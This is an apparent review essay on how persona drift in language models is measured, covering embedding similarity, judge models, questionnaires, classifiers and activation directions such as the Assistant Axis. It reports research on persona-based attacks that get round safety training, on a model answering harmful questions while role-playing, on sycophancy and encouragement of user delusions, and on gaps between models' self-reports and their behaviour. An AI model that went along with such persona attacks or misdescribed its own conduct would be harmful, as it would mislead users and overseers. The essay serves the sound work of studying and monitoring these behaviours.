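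A test of this case would hold the persona fixed while the topic changes. Luo and Laban ran a test that looks similar, but each persona kept its own occupation, city and problem to discuss in all ten of its conversations. They joined the client's messages from each conversation into one text and found the nearest other conversation. It had the same persona in 50% to 99% of cases, depending on the models, against 2% by chance. Matching on topic alone could have produced this result. The chance level also implies a comparison among about 50 personas, although the dataset has 500.

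The opposite problem arises when a small change in wording reverses the meaning. Cao took sentences from the same test, negated them automatically, and compared the cosines from ten encoders. For "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", the encoder gte-base gave a similarity of 0.82 to a close paraphrase and 0.94 to the sentence's own negation. In 99% of cases across the encoders, a sentence was closer to its negation than to one that people considered dissimilar. The figure was 52% for roughly similar sentences and about 23% for very similar ones.

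The same thing happens with text that language models write. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) compared a model's conclusion, the correct answer and the negated correct answer. Of the three pairs, the correct answer and the model's conclusion were the most similar, followed by the correct answer and its negation. So a model that reversed its position in a debate might show less drift than one that kept its position but changed its example.

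Embeddings probably also place polite refusals close to polite agreements. "I'd be glad to help with your tax return" and "I'm afraid I can't help with your tax return" share their topic, their tone and most of their words. Cao's sentences are ordinary statements rather than refusals, so the size of the effect for refusals is unknown. Anyone who measures drift in safety behaviour should check it before relying on an embedding.

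Often the vector contains the missing information, but the cosine obscures it by weighting every dimension equally. Cao made encoders more sensitive to negation by reweighting their dimensions. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that reweighting also helps with expressions of measurement. Learned weights raised one encoder's accuracy on pairwise comparisons from 68% to 74%. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead trains the encoder itself, using examples of negated and hedged sentences.

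Length and format also affect the distance between embeddings. Nastase and Merlo cite earlier evidence that embeddings encode sentence length, and Wang's anchors suggest an effect of grammatical form. Chat models may write longer answers or use more bullet points as a conversation goes on, and either change would add to the measured drift. To estimate how much, a researcher can have a model rewrite a response at half the length, as a list, or in different words, and measure each version's embedding distance from the original. These distances show how much drift occurs with no change of persona or position.

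### Crowded vectors

If an encoder spread its vectors evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would have a cosine close to 0, typically within 0.05 for vectors of 384 numbers. Many encoders instead crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measured it by the average cosine between randomly chosen words. As the paper points out, if that average is 0.99, a cosine of 0.95 means that two items are less alike than an average random pair. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports average cosines between 0.78 and 0.98 for random sentences in four Turkish encoders not trained for similarity.

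Contrastive training reduces the crowding but doesn't always remove it. Tacheny (2026) compared cosines from six widely used encoders with human ratings from 0 to 1 in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. Tacheny corrects for this by fitting each encoder's cosines to the human scale.

The average cosine similarity between unrelated responses acts as a floor when measuring drift. If the floor is 0.75, drift will rarely exceed 0.25 however much a conversation changes, so a drift of 0.2 covers most of the available range. If the floor is 0.1, the same drift covers less than a quarter of the range. Readers can tell these cases apart if a study reports the floor alongside its drift scores.

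An encoder with a high floor can still rank pairs well. In Tacheny's comparison, e5-base was one of the most crowded encoders and also agreed best with the human order. Ranking does suffer from a related defect, in which a few dimensions contain much of the variation. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) showed that these "rogue" dimensions can dominate the cosine. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested 19 ways of comparing vectors on 19 encoders. In the nine encoders where a single dimension had more than 1% of the variance, the best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation with the correct labels. In the other ten, which included most of those trained for similarity, the gain was 0.001. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions from the crowded encoders, cosine recovered most of the loss.

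A simpler fix is to subtract the average vector from every embedding. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that this brings the average cosine between randomly chosen embeddings close to 0 however unevenly they are spread, so a low average after this step is not evidence that the encoder uses its dimensions well.

### Can cosine similarity be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) made a more basic criticism in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied recommender systems that learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. Multiplying the first number of every item vector by 3 and dividing the first number of every user vector by 3 leaves all the predictions the same, but the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their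 cosine rises to 0.8. If training doesn't favour one version over the other, the cosine is arbitrary.

Steck and colleagues' proof covers linear models trained with one kind of penalty on large values. Under another common penalty, the cosine is unique. They expected similar or worse problems in deep networks, where several penalties operate at once, but did not demonstrate them. One of their remedies was to train with cosine similarity from the start.

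*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that this remedy is enough and that many sentence encoders already use it. If training keeps every vector at length 1, the dimensions can't be stretched arbitrarily, because that would change the lengths. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 only after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed their angles. Bouhsine's proof misses some special cases. For example, the two items above, scaled to length 1, can be stretched in one dimension and shrunk in the other so that both keep that length while their cosine goes from 0 to 0.5. With many texts whose vectors point in varied directions, no such change keeps every vector at length 1, so his conclusion holds.

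The original criticism therefore has limited force against the contrastively trained encoders that a drift study would normally use, and applies more to vectors from models without such training. But Bouhsine's argument shows only that the cosine is well defined, and a well-defined cosine can still give a sentence and its negation a high similarity. A different formula is unlikely to change that. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Ai (2026) proposes a formula that gives full similarity to vectors whose components have the same order, and reports better agreement with human ratings on 11 models. Parupudi did not test Ai's formula, but the rank-based formula that Parupudi did test helped only with crowded encoders.

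### A plateau without an attractor

If distance from the first turn rises and then levels off, the conversation has not necessarily reached an attractor, because a random walk with no attractor produces the same curve.

Let x(t) be the vector of the response at turn t, scaled to length 1, so that it is a point on a sphere. At each turn it takes a step of fixed size in a random direction:

x(t+1) = c x(t) + √(1 − c²) n(t).

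Here n(t) is a unit vector perpendicular to x(t), with every such direction equally likely, so the cosine between successive responses is always c. Because n(t) averages to zero, the expected value of x(t+1), given x(t), is c x(t). Each turn therefore multiplies the expected similarity to the start by c. That similarity begins at 1, so after t turns its expected value is c^t, and the expected drift is 1 − c^t. For c = 0.95, this gives the following values.

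| Turns | Similarity to the start | Drift from the start | Drift from the previous turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

The walk never slows down and has no preferred region. The curve flattens because, in hundreds of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the starting one. Once the similarity to the start has fallen to about zero, more steps can't reduce it. Even a single walk then looks settled, because in 384 dimensions its similarity to the start typically stays within about 0.05 of zero. A standard relaxation curve would fit these values very well and give a "settling time" of about 20 turns.

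An encoder that gives unrelated texts high similarity makes a freely wandering conversation look even more as if it stays near its starting point. Suppose all responses share a component that gives unrelated ones a cosine of 0.75, and the rest of each vector follows a random walk. If successive responses have a cosine of 0.95, the expected similarity to the start after t turns is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8^t. Expected drift, which is one minus this similarity, reaches 0.22 by turn 10 and never passes 0.25.

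In this walk, an intervention can also lower drift without pulling the conversation back towards its persona. If it makes each step smaller, so that c is 0.97 instead of 0.95, drift at turn 20 falls from 0.64 to 0.46. The lower drift in SPASM could come from smaller steps or from a pull towards the persona.

A random walk serves as a null model, although speakers in real conversations return to earlier subjects and follow instructions. Showing that a conversation settles requires evidence that a random walk wouldn't produce. The distance between consecutive turns can provide some of this evidence, because it stays constant in a random walk but shrinks as a conversation approaches a fixed point. A constant distance doesn't rule out an attractor, because sampled text may keep moving within a region.

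Comparing late turns with one another handles that case better. In the walk with c = 0.95, turns 50 and 70 have an expected similarity of 0.36, the same as turns 0 and 20. In a conversation that has settled in a region, similarity between late turns stops falling as the gap grows, so turns 50 and 70 are about as similar as turns 50 and 60. That similarity has to be well above the floor for unrelated responses, or crowding alone could explain it. It should also be higher than the similarity between different conversations on the same topic, because similarity also levels off in a conversation that merely keeps to its subject.

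Comparing conversations with different openings is a separate check for a random walk. Two independent walks do not approach each other, and any similarity they had at the start is multiplied by c² each turn. If the responses at turn 50 are more alike across conversations than the opening responses were, a random walk can't be the reason.

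## Judge scores, questionnaires and persona classifiers

An encoder compares whole texts, so differences in topic and wording can obscure the feature a researcher wants to measure. With a judge model, the researcher can name that feature in an instruction, such as "Rate from 1 to 5 how firmly the assistant refuses." A capable judge can follow this instruction even when the refusal is polite and stays on topic. The score still depends on the rubric, the scale, the text the judge receives and how its answer is converted to a number, and each of these can create apparent drift or hide real drift.

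### From a reply to a number

In *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study assistants that learn a user's preferences during a conversation, so by "persona drift" they mean errors in the assistant's record of the user, not changes in the assistant's own character. Their judge, GPT-5.1, receives the dialogue history, the latest message, the preferences established so far and one reply. It gives a 1 to a reply that contradicts or ignores those preferences, a 3 to one that makes limited use of them, and a 5 to one that is strongly personalised. The researchers average the scores at each turn, rescale them from 1–5 to 0–100, and fit a straight line whose slope is the rate of change per turn.

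The slope is calculated as if the step from 1 to 2 were equal to the step from 4 to 5, but the rubric only ranks the scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret the scores together with pairwise comparisons and human ratings.

The spacing between scores can determine the direction of the measured drift. Suppose a rubric has four levels, "drifted", "partly", "mostly" and "fully in character", numbered 0 to 3. At turn 1 every conversation is at "mostly", and at turn 20 half are at "fully" and half at "partly". The average is 2 both times, so it shows no drift. If "fully" counts as 4, the average rises to 2.5. If instead "partly" counts as 0.5, it falls to 1.75. All three numberings keep the levels in the same order. Reporting the share of replies at each level avoids having to choose a spacing.

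A judge's scale also has a highest and a lowest score. Once a reply has received the highest score for flattery, a more flattering reply can't score any higher, so the curve goes flat while the replies keep getting more flattering.

Judges also rate some traits differently from people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected ratings of the models' behaviour from 151 people and three judge models. The judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with word count, and the people's at only 0.44. If replies get longer during a conversation, a judge's verbosity ratings may therefore rise more steeply than people's would. The choice of judge matters too. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini misclassified replies on subtle traits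 such as sycophancy, and that switching to the larger GPT-4.1 and generating more replies solved the problem.

### What the judge reads

A judge that scores one reply at a time can't detect contradictions with earlier replies. Giving it the conversation history makes this possible, but the judge may then use the earlier replies as its standard. If a character changes slowly, each reply resembles the one before it, so the judge may rate them all as consistent. Researchers can test for this by scoring the same replies with and without their history.

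In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), seven models held 18-turn conversations with a neutral partner, either playing a person with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms or with no assigned persona. At turns 6, 12 and 18, three judge models rated all the turns so far on a 12-item clinical scale from 0 to 36.

Scoring all the turns so far together slows the measured drift. If single-turn scores fell by one point per turn, their running average would fall by only half a point per turn. If a judge instead credited any symptom that had already appeared in the conversation, the score could never fall. Scores did fall for the stronger personas, so the judges can't have consistently scored this way.

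The judges also agreed less as the conversations went on. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between conversations rather than between judges, fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.75 and then 0.69. Longer transcripts may be harder to rate, but the correlation also falls when conversations become more alike, and the average scores of the high and low personas did move closer together.

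### Asking the same question at every turn

Repeating fixed questions during a conversation, as Luo and Laban did, keeps the judge's task constant. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model talk for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as "Always reply in French". The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the other speaker's message with a fixed question, and had the model answer it. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1, using a language detector's confidence for the French instruction.

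Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's. The model is now old, but the method is still useful. It scores answers with a program that always gives the same answer the same score, so random variation in the scorer can't be mistaken for drift. But a program can check only simple features such as language or format.

### ContextEcho

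*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to real work with coding assistants. Its 57 sessions came from 29 volunteers who had used Claude Code or Codex CLI, two programs in which a model edits files and runs commands. The sessions range from 28 to 2,484 user turns. In 42 of them, the software replaced old parts of the transcript with a summary at least once, a step called compaction.

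The researchers copy the session at a chosen point, ask a question in the copy, and then discard the copy so that the question can't affect the rest of the session. The main results use the five questions about coding, out of 25 in total, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 is given only the question and the answer, and scores the answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). In one pair of examples, an answer that committed to Python scored 0, and one that disclaimed any preference scored 3.

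For comparison, the model answers the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. A positive gap means the real session moved the answers away from the assistant style, beyond any effect of length.

The main comparison covers 23 models at up to 12 points in one session of 1,242 user turns. The 22 models tested at every point had gaps from −0.15 to +0.83, and the other, tested at a single point, had a gap of +1.00. Seventeen of the 23 had gaps of at least 0.30. Factual questions such as "What is 7 times 8?" showed no gap in 21 of the 22 models tested on them, so the sessions had not simply made the models worse at answering.

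Most of these models read a session that a Claude model had produced, so their gaps measure how they respond to another model's transcript. Ding and colleagues have not tested how all 23 models would drift in sessions they produced themselves.

### Contracts and counted words

ContextEcho also includes two measures that need no judge. In the contract test, the model must output one bash command (an instruction for a computer's command line) with no introduction or formatting. A program checks whether the answer complies and measures its length. The contract test and the judged score give different rankings of the four Anthropic models in the main comparison.

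| Model | Judged score after filler | Judged score after session | Gap | Difference in compliance, percentage points | Length after session ÷ length after filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 | 53 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 0.72 | 20 | 6.8 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 38 | 7.5 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 | 18 | 7.9 |

The compliance figures pool three sessions, and the length ratios are medians from the main one. Haiku 4.5 drifted most by judged score, and Opus 4.1 didn't drift at all. Ranking the four models by length exactly reverses the order, so Opus 4.1 drifted most on that measure. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that Opus 4.1 was stable only on the judged questions.

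Opus 4.1 also scored just 0.88 after filler, which is already near the bottom of the scale. Llama 3.3 70B had a similar gap of −0.03, but its scores were 2.62 and 2.65. The gap alone therefore doesn't distinguish Llama, which kept the assistant style, from Opus, which hardly showed it in either condition.

The wording of the contract also matters. At one late point, Sonnet 4.6's bash answers were 13.8 times as long after the session as after filler, but the length didn't change when the contract specified the exact output, such as a single word. In a later experiment with Sonnet 5, the first set of format contracts was so easy that all 900 answers passed, so the researchers had to write harder ones to be able to detect any difference.

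In a third test, Ding and colleagues had models continue a coding task and compared the details of each model's next command with what had happened in the session. Models did better when given the real session than when given one from an unrelated task, mostly when the continuation matched the task in progress. Ding and colleagues attribute the improvement to useful information in the transcript rather than to drift.

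The other judge-free measure turns each answer to the 25 questions into six numbers, which the researchers call a behavioural fingerprint:

- hedging phrases, such as "as an AI", per 100 characters
- expressive phrases, such as "I love", per 100 characters
- whether the answer commits to something on a fixed list, such as Python or chess
- the number of long dashes
- the number of paragraph breaks
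- the logarithm of the length

The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the answers vary most. That direction accounted for 35% of the variation, and answers further along it tended to get lower scores from the judge. This is useful evidence that the judge was responding to visible features of the text. The two measures aren't fully independent, though, because the rubric rewards hedging and penalises commitment, and the fingerprint counts both. The list also misses some commitments, such as "My favourite language is Haskell", because Haskell isn't on it.

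### A jump instead of a slope

The drift in ContextEcho mostly appeared early. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step (a single message from the user or the assistant). Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap after 5 steps and a gap of 0.68 after 25. Across all 57 sessions, Sonnet 5's gap was present at the first measurement and shrank slightly afterwards. Compaction changed it by only −0.03 on average. Dividing a gap by the number of turns would misrepresent these sessions as drifting slowly and steadily.

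Shuffled and unrelated sessions produced about the same gap as the original. The score therefore seems to depend on whether the model has been reading real coding work, and hardly at all on the order of events. This differs from the usual picture, in which a conversation moves step by step towards a new state.

Ding and colleagues also disturbed the drifted sessions by inserting a short exchange that reminded the model that it is an AI without aesthetic preferences and demonstrated a one-line answer. Sonnet 5's average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91. Similar exchanges without the reminder raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16. The effect of the reminder lasted for at least 100 more messages. If the drifted style were an attractor, the answers would have returned to it. But the reminder stayed in the transcript, and it is practically an instruction to give answers that score highly on the rubric.

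### How closely do judges agree?

To check the judge, Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 score 190 of the same answers, from 19 models at one late point in the main session. The two judges agreed exactly on 61.1% of the answers and to within one level on 93.7%.

Cohen's κ corrects exact agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The reported κ of 0.42 implies a chance agreement of about 33%, since (0.61 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.42. The judges therefore achieved about 42% of the possible improvement over chance. Spearman's ρ, which was 0.75, compares only how the judges rank the answers. If one judge always scored exactly one level below the other, ρ would be 1 even though they never gave the same score.

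A constant difference of that kind would not affect a drift rate, because it cancels when one turn's score is subtracted from another's, but irregular disagreement does not cancel. The scores differed by one level for 32.6% of answers and by at least two for 6.3%, so the average squared difference is at least 0.326 × 1 + 0.063 × 4, or about 0.58. If neither judge is stricter and their errors are independent and of the same typical size, each judge's errors have a standard deviation of about 0.54 points.

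With one answer per turn, the measured change between two turns would then have an error of about 0.76 points, as large as most of the gaps in the study. Averaging five answers at each of 12 evenly spaced points and fitting a line would reduce the error in the total fall from first to last to about 0.22. Even then, judge error alone could easily produce a fall of 0.4 in a single session, and random variation in the answers would add further error.

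Neither coefficient measures whether the judges agree about change over time, because all 190 answers come from the same point in the session. A high ρ may reflect differences between models or questions that both judges recognise easily.

Judges can also agree on a wrong result when the sample is small. With five answers per condition, both judges gave DeepSeek V3 a gap of −1.00. When the researchers repeated the test through another provider with 125 answers per condition, the gaps were +0.44 and +0.54. They attribute the original result to the small sample and to empty answers from the first provider. For Haiku 4.5, the judges disagreed at first, with gaps of +0.80 and −0.20, but a larger test gave +0.90 and +0.82.

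When drift is weak, its measured sign can depend on the judge. Across the 57 sessions, five judges gave Sonnet 5 average gaps between −0.12 and +0.17. However, all five gave Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 larger gaps than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Ding and colleagues therefore rely more on comparisons between models and on the judge-free measures than on the size of any one gap.

### Questionnaires

A questionnaire removes the judge by having the model rate itself. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues could compare the two approaches directly because their clinical scale has matching self-report and observer forms. Between turns 6 and 18, the models' self-reports showed almost no drift (+0.20 points for the high-symptom persona and 0.00 for the moderate one). Judges' ratings of the same conversations fell by 3.50 points for the high-symptom persona (about 0.3 per turn) and 2.40 for the moderate one (about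 0.2 per turn).

The self-reports probably stayed stable because the persona's description remains in the model's input throughout the conversation. The questionnaire covers much the same things as the description, so the model can answer from it regardless of what it has said to its partner. The fall in the judges' ratings is not conclusive either, because the partner asked only simple, neutral questions, and later topics may have given the models fewer occasions to show symptoms.

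Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues checked the judges against five psychologists on 20 short narratives and found close agreement (intraclass correlation 0.95). These were single texts, so the check doesn't cover ratings of 18 accumulated turns. In a separate experiment with such narratives, models without a persona rated themselves at 14.7 out of 36 on average, but the judges gave their writing only 2.2. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) accordingly treats a model's description of itself and its observable behaviour as separate quantities.

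Self-report might also fail because most questionnaires are about human traits. Contreras tested this with 300 items about habits of language models, such as refusing harmless requests, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models. The models' answers were consistent and formed five clear factors. But across models, the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings of behaviour was only 0.09. For caution, the trait human raters rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), which used standard human questionnaires on 12 open models, also found a mismatch between self-reports and behaviour.

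These comparisons are between models in fresh conversations. A questionnaire could track changes within one model even if it ranks models badly, but the ADHD experiment gives little reason to expect that.

Contreras's results also show the risk of validating one automatic measure against another. On a factor covering how fully a model engages with a request, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher without human ratings would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. With 25 models, the difference is barely statistically significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

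Measuring drift with judges or questionnaires also requires a baseline. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compares later behaviour with the first measurement in the same conversation, and notes that this captures stability, not fidelity to the intended persona. A model that plays its character wrongly from the start and never changes would show no drift on this metric.

### Classifiers and their borders

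A persona classifier gives each reply one label from a fixed set, even if the reply fits none of the personas, unless the researcher adds a category such as "other". The label can stay the same when replies change a lot, and it can switch after a trivial change if a reply is near the border between two personas.

Suppose the warmth of each reply varies randomly around a fixed average, independently of earlier replies. If the border between "friendly" and "neutral" lies exactly at the average, the label changes on half of all turns. If the border lies two standard deviations away, the label changes on only about 4% of turns. The behaviour is the same in both cases, but the persona looks unstable under one classifier and stable under the other.

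Physicists met this problem when they converted chaotic measurements into strings of symbols, writing 0 for values below a threshold and 1 for values above it. For example, one chaotic rule for numbers between 0 and 1 doubles any number below 0.5 and replaces any other number with twice its distance from 1. With the threshold at 0.5, all 1,024 strings of length 10 can occur. With the threshold at 0.75, every number above it leads to one below 0.5, so two 1s can't occur in a row and only 144 strings remain. An observer would see a much more regular system, in which the state labelled 1 never lasts longer than one step. The rule also has fixed points at 0 and 2/3, which get different labels with the first threshold and the same label with the second, so a misplaced threshold can also change how many fixed points a system seems to have.

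The topological entropy, which is the growth rate of the number of possible strings, is about 0.69 with the first threshold and 0.48 with the second. In *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*, Bollt and colleagues (2000) found that the measured entropy rises and falls in irregular steps as the threshold moves away from its correct place. Moving a threshold closer can therefore make the estimate worse, and a result may survive a small shift only because it lies on a flat step.

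Their analysis concerns deterministic chaos, and no one knows where the correct border between two personas is, or whether one exists. Researchers can still estimate how much their choice of border matters. They can classify paraphrases of the same reply and count how often the label changes, or count a switch only when the classifier's probability for the new persona is well above one half.

Merging classes can also make a measure less sensitive to labelling disagreements. Zhang and colleagues classify an assistant's response to new information about a user by whether it commits the information to its record, defers the decision or ignores the information. When a second annotating process and human auditors disagreed about a label, it was usually over "defer" versus "ignore". One of the study's measures counts these two as the same because both avoid storing an unsupported preference, so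 those disagreements don't affect it.

### Separate sources for separate measures

Zhang and colleagues also avoid using one judge for everything, and have the judge model score only the replies. They compare the assistant's record of the user with reference labels, and define drift as the average probability that the record assigns to anything other than the correct preference. Decisions to commit, defer or ignore have their own reference labels. This is meant to stop the judge's opinion of a reply from determining conclusions about the record behind it. A fluent reply can accompany a wrong record, and a judge asked about both might infer one from the other, so the two measures would agree even when the record was wrong.

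Agreement between measures is informative when they come from separate sources. Removing the component that decides whether to update the record lowered the judged alignment of replies from 82.9 to 78.8 and raised drift in the record from 10.1 to 15.4. An error by the judge could not have produced both changes. By contrast, in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, the same set of models played the personas and judged them. The paper notes that using a panel of judges reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it.

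The separation in Zhang and colleagues' study has limits. They trained their system with rewards for accurate records and correct decisions, which gives it an advantage on those measures. Some competing systems also do not explicitly decide whether to commit, defer or ignore, so the researchers inferred a decision from the systems' behaviour. They therefore treat the decision measures as diagnostic and base their main comparison on the replies and human ratings.

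## Internal activations as the state

Encoders and judges work from the text of a reply. Researchers who can run a model themselves can also record its activations while it writes. The activations add no information to the transcript, but a persona may be easier to find in them than in the text. To get a drift score, researchers reduce millions of numbers per turn to one, and the score depends on the method they use.

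### From activations to one number per turn

In a transformer, each token has a vector that passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that certain directions in the space of these vectors correspond to features of the text. A persona direction is one along which a trait grows stronger. Researchers usually find it as follows:

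1. Pick a layer.
2. Ask the model a set of questions twice, once with an instruction to show the trait and once with an instruction to avoid it.
3. Discard the replies that did not follow their instruction.
4. Average the vectors at the chosen layer over all the tokens of each reply, and then over all the replies of each kind.
5. Subtract the average without the trait from the average with it.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies this recipe to altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept a pair only if the altruistic reply scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50.

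If v is the persona direction and h(t) is the average vector over the tokens of the reply at turn t, the score for that turn is the projection

p(t) = h(t)·v / |v|.

Drift from the first turn is p(t) − p(1). Suppose the vectors had only two numbers and v were (3, 4), which has length 5. A reply with the average vector (10, 5) has a projection of (30 + 20)/5 = 10. If the next reply has the average vector (6, 8), its projection is (18 + 32)/5 = 10 again. The activations have moved 5 units, but at right angles to v, so the measured drift is zero.

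Activation vectors in real models have thousands of numbers, and the projection discards movement in every direction except one. Averaging over tokens also hides changes within a reply, so one that starts in persona and ends out of it can have the same average as one that is half in persona throughout. The model also uses stored information from earlier tokens at every layer. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate connections to the previous 100 tokens when Llama 3 70B processes the next one. Each connection carries 128 numbers, or about 8 million in total, and none of these enters the score directly.

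The projection can also change when something other than the persona changes. If a direction for formality has a cosine of 0.3 with the persona direction, a reply that moves 10 units towards formality also moves 3 units along the persona direction. *Many Are My Names* (2026) corrects for this kind of overlap when testing which internal features move a model between personas. It uses randomly chosen features to estimate how much movement the cosine alone would produce, and takes that as the baseline.

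### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used persona directions to measure how far a model is from its default character. They told Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and asked the same 240 questions in every role. With five versions of each role's instruction, this gave 1,200 replies per role. They used a judge model to remove replies that didn't take on the role, then averaged the activations from the rest to get the role's vector.

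Principal component analysis showed that the role vectors varied most along a direction with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The models' default replies lay almost at the consultant end. This main direction might have a different meaning in other models, so Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations of the default replies minus the average of the role vectors. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this axis and the main direction was above 0.71 in all three models.

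This axis runs from a single character, the Assistant, to an average of everything else. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations far from the Assistant end, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose, while Qwen often claimed to be a human with a birthplace and years of experience. A low projection therefore shows that a model has left its default character but not which character it has adopted. The mystical prose resembles the late stage of Claude Opus 4's self-play, but the researchers did not test Claude models or self-play.

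They then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations per topic area for each pairing of user and model. In coding and writing conversations, the projection stayed in the Assistant's range. In therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness, it moved well away from that range for all three models and all three simulated users. The curves average only the conversations still running at each turn, so part of their movement could come from conversations ending early.

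Lu and colleagues embedded about 15,000 user messages and used regression to predict the projection of the model's next reply from each message. The 
predictions were fairly good, with an R² between 0.53 and 0.77, but R² was only 0.10 for the change in projection since the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest message rather than on its previous position.

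If so, the projection mostly reflects the input u(t) and depends little on its own previous values, which would make it a poor candidate for a state. But the regression pooled all four topic areas, and an embedding easily separates a debugging request from an emotional confession, so much of the R² could come from differences between topic areas. A more direct test would predict the next projection from the latest message, then check whether adding the previous projection improves the prediction.

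The same question applies to one of Lu and colleagues' case studies. A user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and the projection fell. It rose back into the Assistant's range over several requests for ordinary explanations. Qwen then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently answered earlier harmful questions. Lu and colleagues describe this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor". However, if the latest message largely determines the position, ordinary requests would raise the projection even without an attractor.

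### Position, behaviour and capping

To relate position to behaviour, the researchers had the models play a role for one turn and then asked a harmful question. The correlation between the projection in the first turn and the rate of harmful replies in the second was 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, so the projection accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful replies. Projections near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful replies, so a high projection is more informative about safety than a low one.

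Lu and colleagues also intervened on the activations, using a method they call activation capping. At each token, the software replaces the vector h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2v and the projection becomes 5. If the projection is already 7, nothing changes. They set τ near the typical projection of default replies and applied the cap at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

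Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get round safety training, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same evaluations, so the reduction on new prompts may be smaller. They also replayed the user messages from conversations in which the models had encouraged a user's delusions or isolation. The capped models responded more cautiously and suggested contact with other people.

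This is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour. But the cap itself prevents the projection from falling, so the experiment can't show whether an uncapped conversation would return to the Assistant after a disturbance.

### Does the projection predict the trait?

The Assistant Axis extends earlier work by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), whose *Persona Vectors* automated the recipe above. The automated version needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Chen and colleagues proposed using the resulting vectors both to control traits and to monitor them. According to Lu and colleagues, the vectors can detect changes in a model's behaviour caused by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. However, this compares a model before and after training, whereas drift is change between turns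 while the model stays fixed.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) uses persona vectors to predict behaviour before a conversation begins, by projecting onto them the activations at the last token of the operator's instructions. It checks the projections against the trait level specified in the instructions. This shows whether the activations reflect the instructions, but not how the model will behave, since a model told to be very sycophantic may still disagree with a user. The projections also had quite different scales for different traits, so a 2-unit fall in sycophancy may not be as large a change as a 2-unit fall in empathy.

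Steering, which adds a multiple of v to the activations, gives more direct evidence about expressed traits. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model towards each of ten personality traits at four strengths, and judge models from three companies rated the replies. The ratings generally rose with steering strength, although the model resisted some traits because of its safety training. The judges agreed with each other, so the result is unlikely to come from one judge's preferences.

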